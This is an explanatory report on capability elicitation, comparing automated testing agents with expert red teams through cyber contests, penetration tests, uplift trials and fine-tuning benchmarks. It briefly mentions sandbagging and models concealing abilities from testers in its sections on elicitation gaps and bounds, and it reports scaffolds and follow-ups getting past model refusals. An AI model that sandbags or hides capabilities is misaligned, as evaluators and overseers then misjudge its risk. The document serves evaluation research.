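# Capability elicitation by automated testing agents compared with expert human red teams

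## What capability elicitation is and what is being compared

Capability elicitation means finding out how much a finished AI model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators do this to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, build a biological weapon or speed up AI research. They reword the instructions, connect the model to tools, give it more computing power or train it a little further, and record how the results change. The current official definition comes from NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union. It describes elicitation as unlocking or improving a model's abilities after training to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. That level need not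 be the highest possible. A firm choosing a customer-service model wants to know how it usually performs, while a government worried about misuse wants to know how well it could perform for a determined user.

Testing for misuse has traditionally relied on expert red teams, made up of scarce, skilled people who stand in for a capable adversary and try to get dangerous performance out of a model. An automated testing agent is an AI system that designs, runs or improves tests of another model with little human direction, and it can work on many models at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether it draws out as much capability as the experts do, and much of the difficulty is in defining that question precisely.

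### Why a finished model has no single score

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into output, but valid measurements of the same model can still give very different scores. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and alter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer, but surpassed the expert human baseline on the same test after OpenAI's researchers trained it further. The zero describes what a member of the public gets from the model as released, and the higher score describes what someone able to retrain it could get.

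Smaller changes also affect scores. A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of steps. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite results showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. They argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength.

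Later measurements do not support that as a general rule. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three production scaffolds and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also repeated runs with nothing changed. No scaffold was consistently best. On their larger set of software tasks, eight of the twelve pairwise differences between scaffolds were within 5 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as repeating the same test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and similarly found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds.

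Liu and Han also found exceptions that matter for elicitation. One scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. A tester who uses a single respectable scaffold will usually miss little of a model's capability, but will occasionally miss a lot, and can't notice this without trying a second scaffold.

### Methods in order of effort

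Prompting is the cheapest method. A tester clarifies the task, adds solved examples or asks the model to reason step by step. This requires no training, although longer inputs and answers cost more to run.

A model with tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter can run its own code and see whether it works instead of guessing. Tools can also raise a score by letting the model look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by two families of models fetched the published fix from the internet. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

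A tester can also give the model several attempts. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This figure is relevant to an adversary who can recognise a success, for instance because an exploit either works or does not, but much less relevant when nobody can tell which answer is correct. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, is one way to choose in that case, but Wallace and colleagues found that it brought no improvement on two biology tests.

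Building a scaffold takes engineering labour, because someone has to decide what the model sees at each step, how the software shortens a long history, and when the run stops. Mistakes in this work can greatly lower the score. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference that has nothing to do with the model's ability.

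Several agents working together can divide a task or criticise each other's answers, but the benefit depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding prompts, tools and total computing equal. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides into parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent exceeded about 45% accuracy. Because total computing was fixed, the computing a team used for coordination left less for the task itself. A tester with a larger budget need not accept that limit, so these losses are not a reason to leave teams out of a serious test.

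Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected material, is the most demanding method. It requires access to the weights or to a training service, suitable data, and people who know how to train models. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar computing budget and used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. Their work also shows that more effort does not always improve results. In cybersecurity, they briefly tried scaffolding and a simpler kind of fine-tuning, and found both minimally effective.

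### What the methods are worth

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has given an often useful but easily misread figure for the value of all this. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve performance by as much as increasing training compute between five and twenty times. AISI published the protocol on 16 July 2025 and credited the figure only to "research". The apparent source is older. In December 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving models after their initial training and expressed the gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

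compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same improvement through a larger training run alone. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

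"More than" is important because most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, some had gains above 20, and many of these values were lower limits. AISI's wording turned them into a range. The gains varied enormously. One method had a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, had little confidence in any single estimate, and warned that the gains were often specific to one domain. Their examples also come from models of 2023 and earlier. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into models before release, so part of the old gain is already present in the starting score. The figure is good evidence that an unelicited score can be badly misleading, but it isn't a valid multiplier for a 2026 result.

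### The agent as test-taker and the agent as tester

The word "agent" refers to two different roles in this literature. The agent can be the model being tested, as when a model inside a scaffold attacks a practice network or repairs software, and the result measures that model. It can also be the tester, an AI system that writes the prompts, chooses the tools, reads the records of failed attempts, changes the scaffold and runs the test again. The model under test is then a different system, or at least a separate copy.

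Much of the published evidence is about how well agents perform tasks themselves, rather than how well they elicit capabilities from other models. An agent that beats human professionals in a hacking competition would not necessarily be better than them at bringing out another model's ability to hack. The two skills overlap, since building a scaffold is a software task and good programmers are likely to be good at it. But a tester also has to judge why an attempt failed. A crash, a refusal or a cut-off message may be fixable in an hour, while a mistake in reasoning may be a true limit of the model. An agent's own task performance gives little information about how well it can make that judgement.

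Direct evidence on testers is thinner but growing. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that automatically rewrites scaffolds and raised one model's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, without changing the model. Other agents change the model itself. An agent in *PostTrainBench* (2026) trained a small Google model to 89% on a benchmark where Google's release scored 67%, and a team of agents in *Athanor* (2026) brought a raw model up to the general level of its vendor's release.

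The phrase "automated evaluation" also causes confusion. In the NAAIMES guidance, it means scoring without a human judging each answer, so a test can be automated in that sense even when people do all the eliciting.

### A scale of automation

It helps to place each study on a scale according to who adapts the test to the model.

- **Fixed script.** Every model gets the same prompts, tools and token budget, which is the cap on how much text it may read and write during one attempt. This makes for cheap and comparable results, but nobody corrects a set-up that happens to suit one model badly.
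- **Agent tuned by people.** The model under test runs as an agent, and staff revise its prompts and scaffold after reading what went wrong.
- **Agent that tunes the test itself.** An automated testing agent makes the revisions. In the mildest form a language model rewrites the prompts, which NAAIMES already lists as an alternative to doing it by hand. In the most ambitious form the agent also carries out fine-tuning.
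- **Expert working with an agent.** A specialist supplies ideas and judgement about the domain, and hands much of the building and running to an automated testing agent.

AISI's protocol gives a fair picture of what tuning by people involves. It is a checklist that AISI's Science of Evaluations team drew up to make experiments in different risk areas comparable. Its items on scientific rigour include setting a baseline, running a pilot study, and keeping the final test questions out of the tuning. Others cover shared records, including records of what did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat it. The rest cover what AISI calls craftsmanship, such as fixing egregious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this craft as evolving norms and admits that methods transfer poorly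 between models and tasks. An agent can easily follow the procedural items, but it is doubtful whether it can supply the craft that experts add to a checklist.

The scale also shows that the comparison relevant to replacing experts is between an agent that tunes the test itself and an expert working with an equally good agent. If tuning by an agent beats a fixed script, that shows only that tuning helps. Comparing the agent with a specialist working alone isn't the right test either, because specialists in 2026 can use agents too.

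### The elicitation gap

The difference between two ways of testing has a simple definition:

elicitation gap = expert-led score − automated score

The agent's and the experts' scores must come from the same model on the same held-out tasks, which the testers set aside during tuning and use only for the final result. Both sides also need equal access to the model and equal budgets. If the experts can fine-tune the model but the agent can only prompt it, the difference between their scores measures the value of fine-tuning.

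Equal budget is harder to define than equal access. A cap on tokens alone leaves out the cost of the experts' working hours. A cap on total spending includes that cost, so the automated side can make many more attempts for the same money. Both are defensible, the token cap for comparing skill and the spending cap for helping an organisation decide how to use its money.

Suppose an automated testing agent and an expert-led team each test the same model on 50 held-out tasks. The agent gets the model to solve 24 tasks (48%) and the expert-led team gets it to solve 31 (62%), so the elicitation gap is 14 percentage points. A year later, someone publishes a better method that gets the same model to solve 40 tasks (80%). The expert-led test therefore missed at least 18 points of the model's ability, and the automated test missed at least 32.

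| | Tasks solved of 50 | Score | Points below the later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing agent | 24 | 48% | 32 |
| Expert-led team | 31 | 62% | 18 |
| Better method, one year later | 40 | 80% | 0 |

Testers can observe the elicitation gap but not the shortfall from the model's true ceiling. Nobody could have calculated the last column at the time of the test, and even the 80% may not be that ceiling. If the experts had also solved only 24 tasks, the gap would have been zero and both tests would still have missed at least 32 points. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Both scores may also be too low for the same reason, such as a token budget that stops the model while its score is still rising, or sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

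The gap in the example could also be due to chance. Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of about 12 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A single run on 50 tasks would therefore be weak evidence of even a 14-point gap, and finding no gap on so few tasks would be very weak evidence that none exists.

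The gap can also be negative. Agents can keep trying variations without tiring, so they may elicit more than the experts do.

### Two kinds of bound

The tolerable gap depends on what the test is for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for. Both use similar techniques and rely on a substitute. A red team stands in for the human adversary, while the developer constructs a version of the model to represent the worst it might plausibly do on its own.

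Redwood Research proposes judging a human red team by whether it is more capable than the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors are less capable than the whole open-source community, but they can read whatever it publishes, so they can keep ahead of a lone attacker if they repeat the test as methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, a red team would have to account for everything that researchers may later invent, which Redwood Research considers probably impossible.

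Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss is human-bounding elicitation that specifies the adversary. They assumed someone with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. Their result is a reasonable limit for that person, but it does not cover a government with ten times the money.

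The same test applies when an automated testing agent replaces the red team, and the result depends on the adversary. An agent that trails the best specialists by 14 points may still be far more capable than a novice acting alone, so the gap does not matter if the adversary is such a novice. If the adversary is a well-funded group with both specialists and agents, an agent that only matches an unaided specialist is not capable enough. The elicitation gap is much less informative about behaviour that the model might show unprompted, because a model that conceals an ability may conceal it equally well from both testers.

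An international inspectorate, a body that checks AI models for the parties to an agreement, would mostly use such tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability limit set by the parties. It would also use them to check the figures that developers submit, to choose which models deserve its few experts' time, and to re-examine older models when elicitation methods improve. Too little elicitation can lead the inspectorate to clear a dangerous model, while tuning too closely to the test questions can make a model look more capable than it is. NAAIMES recommends automated evaluation as a complement to manual methods, particularly for baselines and screening alongside periodic human review. Screening is less demanding because an agent only has to rank models well enough to send the right ones to the experts. The inspectorate would need to know how large the elicitation gap is in the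 relevant domain to clear a model without involving the experts.

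## Contests between AI agents and human security testers

Cybersecurity has a tradition of open competition, which makes it easy to set AI agents and skilled people the same tasks. In the usual format, capture the flag, organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a computer system. Competitors score by exploiting the weakness and submitting the string. Organisers can check each answer by matching it against the flag, so nobody has to judge its quality.

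In nearly all of these contests, the agent is the one being tested, so the contests can't measure the elicitation gap. They still provide evidence about elicitation, because when several builders make agents from the same model, the spread in their results shows how much the builder matters. When people work alongside agents, the results also give some idea of what the people add.

### Ten professionals on a university network

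*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and ten professional penetration testers on a network in daily use rather than on puzzles. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The network was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and ordinary student access, and could work for up to ten hours. The AI agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals, and the researchers counted only the agents' first ten hours. They scored each valid finding on its technical difficulty and on the harm the weakness could do to the university.

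Lin and colleagues built a scaffold called ARTEMIS for the study. A supervising model plans the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents that run in parallel, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched between five supervising models.

| Entrant | Rank of 15 | Valid findings | Score |
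|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals, and 82% of its submissions were valid. It cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 an hour in their abstract is the cost of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and had only 55% valid submissions. The study therefore found no agent that was both nearly as good as the best professional and much cheaper than a professional.

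The three GPT-5 entries are more informative about elicitation than the ranking is, because the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a scaffold from earlier security research. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, which partly explains their lower scores. Claude Code refused the task immediately, but the same underlying model did not refuse in ARTEMIS. Jones concludes that evaluations built on such scaffolds understate what models can do. Jones wrote this for Gray Swan, which sells automated red teaming, but the comparison with the model held constant supports the conclusion.

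A standard benchmark would not have revealed this difference. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. Liu and Han's finding that scaffolds usually matter little also came from benchmark tasks. A large network differs from these tasks because the agent has to decide where to look, remember what it has found and keep working for hours. A tester who chose a scaffold by its benchmark score could miss most of what a model can do on a large network.

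ARTEMIS's second place thus owes much to the specialists who designed and tuned it. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS with one of the strongest professionals. If the ranked runs used that version, the agent benefited from the team's study of a rival on the same network.

Lin and colleagues also tested why ARTEMIS missed flaws that people had found. They gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of these flaws, ranging from a detailed description to just the name of the machine. It found all four at least once, though one only with the most detailed hint. The agent could generally exploit a flaw once someone had pointed to it, but had more trouble noticing it unaided. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* similarly describes agents that were highly proficient at directed tasks but did worse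 with less direction. Experts can therefore add a lot to a test by telling the agent where to look, which takes far less time than doing the work themselves.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The test was also shorter than real penetration tests, which usually last one or two weeks. The best professional had studied the network before the timed test began. The sample was too small for statistical tests, so the order of entrants with similar scores means little. The models date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

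### Prizes for the best agent

If results depend so much on who builds the agent, one remedy is to have many people build one. Petrov and Volkov (2025) tested this idea for Palisade Research in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They had reason to distrust results from a single team. Meta reported that models succeeded in 5% of attempts on one class of security task, and Google's Project Zero raised this to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another benchmark, a group including Petrov and Volkov reached 92% in five weeks, compared with a published score of 40%.

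In March 2025 Palisade and the training company Hack The Box ran a 48-hour contest with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool, open to human teams and autonomous agents. Petrov and Volkov had chosen the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best agent came 20th among 403 registered teams. That put it in the top 5% of all teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge.

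The contest is better evidence for trying several agents than for recruiting outsiders, although Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing for the result. The agent they had used to set the difficulty solved 14 of the 20 challenges, but Palisade also entered an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a prompt for such contests, and it solved 19, as many as any outsider's agent. One outside team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another entrant had spent 17, and both agents also solved 19. With only 20 challenges, the contest could not show how much the extra hours helped.

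A larger Hack The Box event later that month was harder. The best agent, CAI, solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th among more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's three agents solved only five, three and two, because Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to work with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. *CAI* (2025), a paper by the agent's developers, reports that the agent was 22nd after three hours, when they stopped running it, and that other teams then overtook it. Neither Palisade's scores nor CAI's final rank therefore shows the limit of a model's ability.

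The agents did leave enough challenges unsolved in this event to estimate a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Petrov and Volkov estimated that the agents had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the median contestant about an hour.

Palisade proposes making such contests routine through elicitation bounties, which pay whoever gets the most out of a model on a given task. Bounties are cheap and produce human scores for comparison, but they can miss the people with the best methods. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive security agents, and none took part, although one it hadn't invited did. A firm with a strong private method may gain little from revealing it. A bounty therefore gives a minimum for what a model can do, and a poor result would be weak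 evidence that the model is safe.

Anthropic has also entered its own model, Claude, in contests. The company's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes seven events that year, including Palisade's first one. Claude placed in the top 3% of PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, but solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. At an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

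Circumstances can also easily affect a rank. At Palisade's event, the Anthropic researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude came fourth among the AI entrants, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come first if it had started on time. In two network defense contests, Claude placed 10th of 28 and 6th of 9, but attackers targeted it less aggressively in one, and in the other it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

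### A newer model or no human operator

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to study how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the resulting uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical participants attempted three chains of attack tasks, half of them with access to chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

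RAND then removed most of the human involvement. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had eight hours.

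The later experiment used newer models, gave the human operator almost no role, and let the model run commands itself instead of giving advice. Because all three changed together, the results do not establish that agents outperform people assisted by AI. RAND tested two of the four combinations of model (older or newer) and use (giving advice or running commands) needed to separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of the new way of using it.

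| | Person consulting a chatbot | Coding agent with little supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested |
| 2026 models | Not tested | Solved every challenge in under an hour |

Other studies suggest that both changes mattered. During PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress when an Anthropic researcher typed in each challenge's details and discussed them in a chat window. It did far better with direct access to a computer set up for security work. The contest and model family were the same throughout, but the challenges differed between phases. But 2025 models running as agents still solved nothing at the hardest contests, so removing the operator would not have been enough for every task.

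Refusals complicate the comparison further. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A patient expert might have got past such refusals more quickly than a novice. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Some of the agents' speed may therefore come from work done in earlier runs.

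Running the 2025 models in the same coding agent would fill one of the two empty cells and cost very little. Filling the other would take months because it requires a new trial with human participants. Even without those results, there is reason not to rely on uplift trials alone. The existing trial measured what novices got out of a chatbot, which by April 2026 seriously underestimated what they could get from a publicly available agent. It included no top experts, so it can't show whether the agent would beat an expert using the same tools.

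### Teams that combine people and agents

Later contests come closer to that comparison, because people and agents increasingly compete together. The largest was NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in November 2025 with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams of agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. It reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall and 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

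The 3.2 figure depends on how the results are averaged. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios, so a challenge that very few human-only teams solved can raise the result a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7. The evidence on speed is mixed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times faster across all teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both report that the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human-only teams.

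People also chose which kind of team to enter. Hack The Box sells security training, including training in the use of AI. It is also hard to determine how much humans contributed to the AI teams. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth with 38 of 45 flags and calls it autonomous, with no manual intervention. But 0ca watched for moments when the agent gave up and encouraged it to try something else. This is a simple form of elicitation, and the agent would have scored lower if the test had ended the first time it gave up.

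By 2026, strong teams that didn't use AI had become hard to find. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event used agents. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the competition, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. The challenges, entrants and tools all changed over that period, and Hack The Box's data can't show how much each contributed to the faster solves. The best teams may also have been the quickest to adopt agents, in which case their rank is weak evidence of what the agents added.

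The Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026 included an AI entrant from KAIST, a South Korean university. *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026) reported it in seventh place partway through the first day, and *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026) reported that it finished 18th in a final for which 20 teams had qualified. The teams ahead of it may also have used AI. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) attributes the winners' success to combining several AI models. This is only one agent at one event, but it is the relevant contest for an inspectorate because it compares an agent working alone with experts who also have agents, and the experts clearly did better.

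The experts' advantage probably lies in unfamiliar problems. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists new mathematical cryptography, custom program logic and flaws that depend on precise timing as areas where agents still struggled in live contests in mid-2026. Such a list needs frequent revision, given how quickly agents came to solve RAND's harder challenges.

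An older dataset seems to favour automation more strongly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,674 users' attempts at 30 security challenges aimed at language models. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with at least some automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. But "automated" mostly means scripts, and more than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions. Users chose their own methods, and the researchers identified automation partly by the number of requests. Persistent users were therefore more likely to count as automated, and persistence itself raises the chance of success. The study did not compare AI agents with expert red teams.

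### The time needed to check findings

Capture-the-flag contests don't measure the work of checking findings, because a captured flag proves that the attack succeeded. In a real inspection, when an agent reports a weakness, someone has to check whether it exists and how serious it is. In the ARTEMIS study, 69 of the professionals' 71 submissions were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, even though a component of the scaffold had already screened the agents' findings for invalid ones. In one case, the agent reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page.

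The hourly costs that Lin and colleagues give for ARTEMIS cover only model usage fees. They exclude pay for the university staff who sorted the submissions, the researcher who watched each agent throughout, and the IT employee who monitored the network. No agent left the permitted area, but an inspectorate could not assume this in advance and would need to supervise its agents in a similar way.

AISI has made the most useful comparison of how much human time different approaches take. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search for security flaws in a staging copy of its own research platform. The staff tried three approaches:

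- **Source code review.** They pointed a commercial coding agent at the code and asked it to act as a security reviewer.
- **Autonomous probing.** They built a test in which an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that it should not have been able to read.
- **Human-led agent.** A security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

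Code review was the easiest approach to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of the reported flaws turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere in the system. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could tell which ones, so code review took the most human time.

Autonomous probing and the human-led agent gave more conclusive results, and both found the same serious flaw. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used under £1,000. AISI adds that the agents might have found more with larger token budgets.

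An agent working alone matched an expert working with an agent on the hardest finding, which is encouraging for automation. But this was one flaw in one system, and AISI does not report how many valid findings each approach produced or whether the two searches were independent. Specialists also built the autonomous test. The result suggests that experts can focus on designing a good test instead of steering every run, which would help organisations that expect to reuse the test many times.

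Tests of a model's safeguards also produce large numbers of results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours for a single operator. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the agent's developers, said that nobody had formally compared it with expert operators, and that skilled people were still better at new kinds of attack and long chains of reasoning. The operator's main job becomes deciding which of several hundred results reflect a real problem and which are errors by the model that scored them.

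An inspectorate can reduce this work by choosing tasks where a computer can confirm success, such as reading a planted file, and by requiring the agent to demonstrate each flaw instead of describing it. Neither measure reveals what the agent missed, so experts also have to search at least some of the same systems themselves, using their own agents.

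## Experiments in which AI agents do the eliciting

The agents in the hacking contests attacked computer systems directly. In a smaller group of experiments, an agent tries to make another model or agent perform better, which is much closer to elicitation. Several of these experiments also include people doing a similar job. The agents have generally done best when they could check every attempt against a reliable score, and less well when they had to work out for themselves what a good result looked like.

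### Searching for better prompts and scaffolds

The kind of automated elicitation that needs the least compute leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for better instructions. A program runs the model on practice tasks and scores its answers. A language model then reads the results and rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the new version if the score goes up. The same loop can revise a scaffold, for example by adding a tool or changing the order of the steps. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called ADAS that searched over complete agent programs and beat hand-made designs.

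Automated improvement can take little computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised a security agent's score by more than 40% relative to its baseline with 8 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that automatic searches for prompts and scaffolds require someone to first specify the task and supply a way to score it. When a tester is testing a model for a new and poorly understood capability, writing that specification may be most of the work.

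### Knowledge that an agent has to ask for

In AppSci-Bench, an agent has to specify and build a second agent that does a job for a business, such as checking supplier invoices or handling airline bookings. The first agent interviews a simulated customer, a language model that gives a rough description and reveals details only when asked. The first agent then writes and submits the software, which the researchers score on held-out cases.

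Claude Opus 5, the best model at questioning the customer, drew out 65% of the requirements, while people drew out 83%. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, compared with three hours for the agents. The people could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so the 83% is the result for people working with an agent. Opus 4.8 alone drew out 59%.

The extra information did not make the people's finished products consistently better:

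| Task | Person with Claude Code, mean of two attempts | Opus 4.8 alone, mean of three builds |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Reviewing contracts | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Bank customer support | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Airline bookings | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Questions about a customer database | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Making slides | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The people led by the most in checking invoices, where the practice data had no examples of several kinds of fault, so a builder had to ask the customer about them. Both people scored 0.99, while the scores of the agent's three builds varied widely. Across all the models, builds that drew out more requirements scored higher, mostly because stronger models both asked more and built better. Among models of similar strength, the relationship was weak.

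These results suggest that agents are at a disadvantage when the relevant knowledge isn't written down. An agent can look up published methods, but it has to notice that something unpublished is missing before it can ask about it. A specialist testing a model in their own field already has much of this unwritten knowledge. An inspectorate could reduce the agent's disadvantage by writing down what its specialists know, or by having one of them answer the agent's questions. Agents may also get better at asking, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that training can teach them to use people's clarifications and feedback.

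The agents were also poor judges of their own progress. In one version of the experiment, each agent wrote its own test, typically with only seven or eight cases, and revised its work until the score stopped rising. In 65% of 132 builds, the agent reached a near-perfect score on its own test, usually within two or three rounds. For Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on these tests, compared with 3.2 points on the held-out cases. Adding the revision loop had no detectable effect on final scores. An automated testing agent that writes its own test could therefore stop long before it has elicited everything the model can do, so someone else should supply the tasks used to measure its success.

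### Fine-tuning compared with the developers' own versions

A new language model starts as a base model, which can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Developers then train it further, a stage called post-training. *PostTrainBench* tests how well AI agents can do this stage. Each agent received one of four small base models, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had to find its own training data and write its own code. The researchers compared the resulting models with the versions that the base models' developers had released.

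| Version of the four models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best agent, March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Trained by the best agent, later version of the paper | 27.9% |
| Released by the developers | 51.1% |

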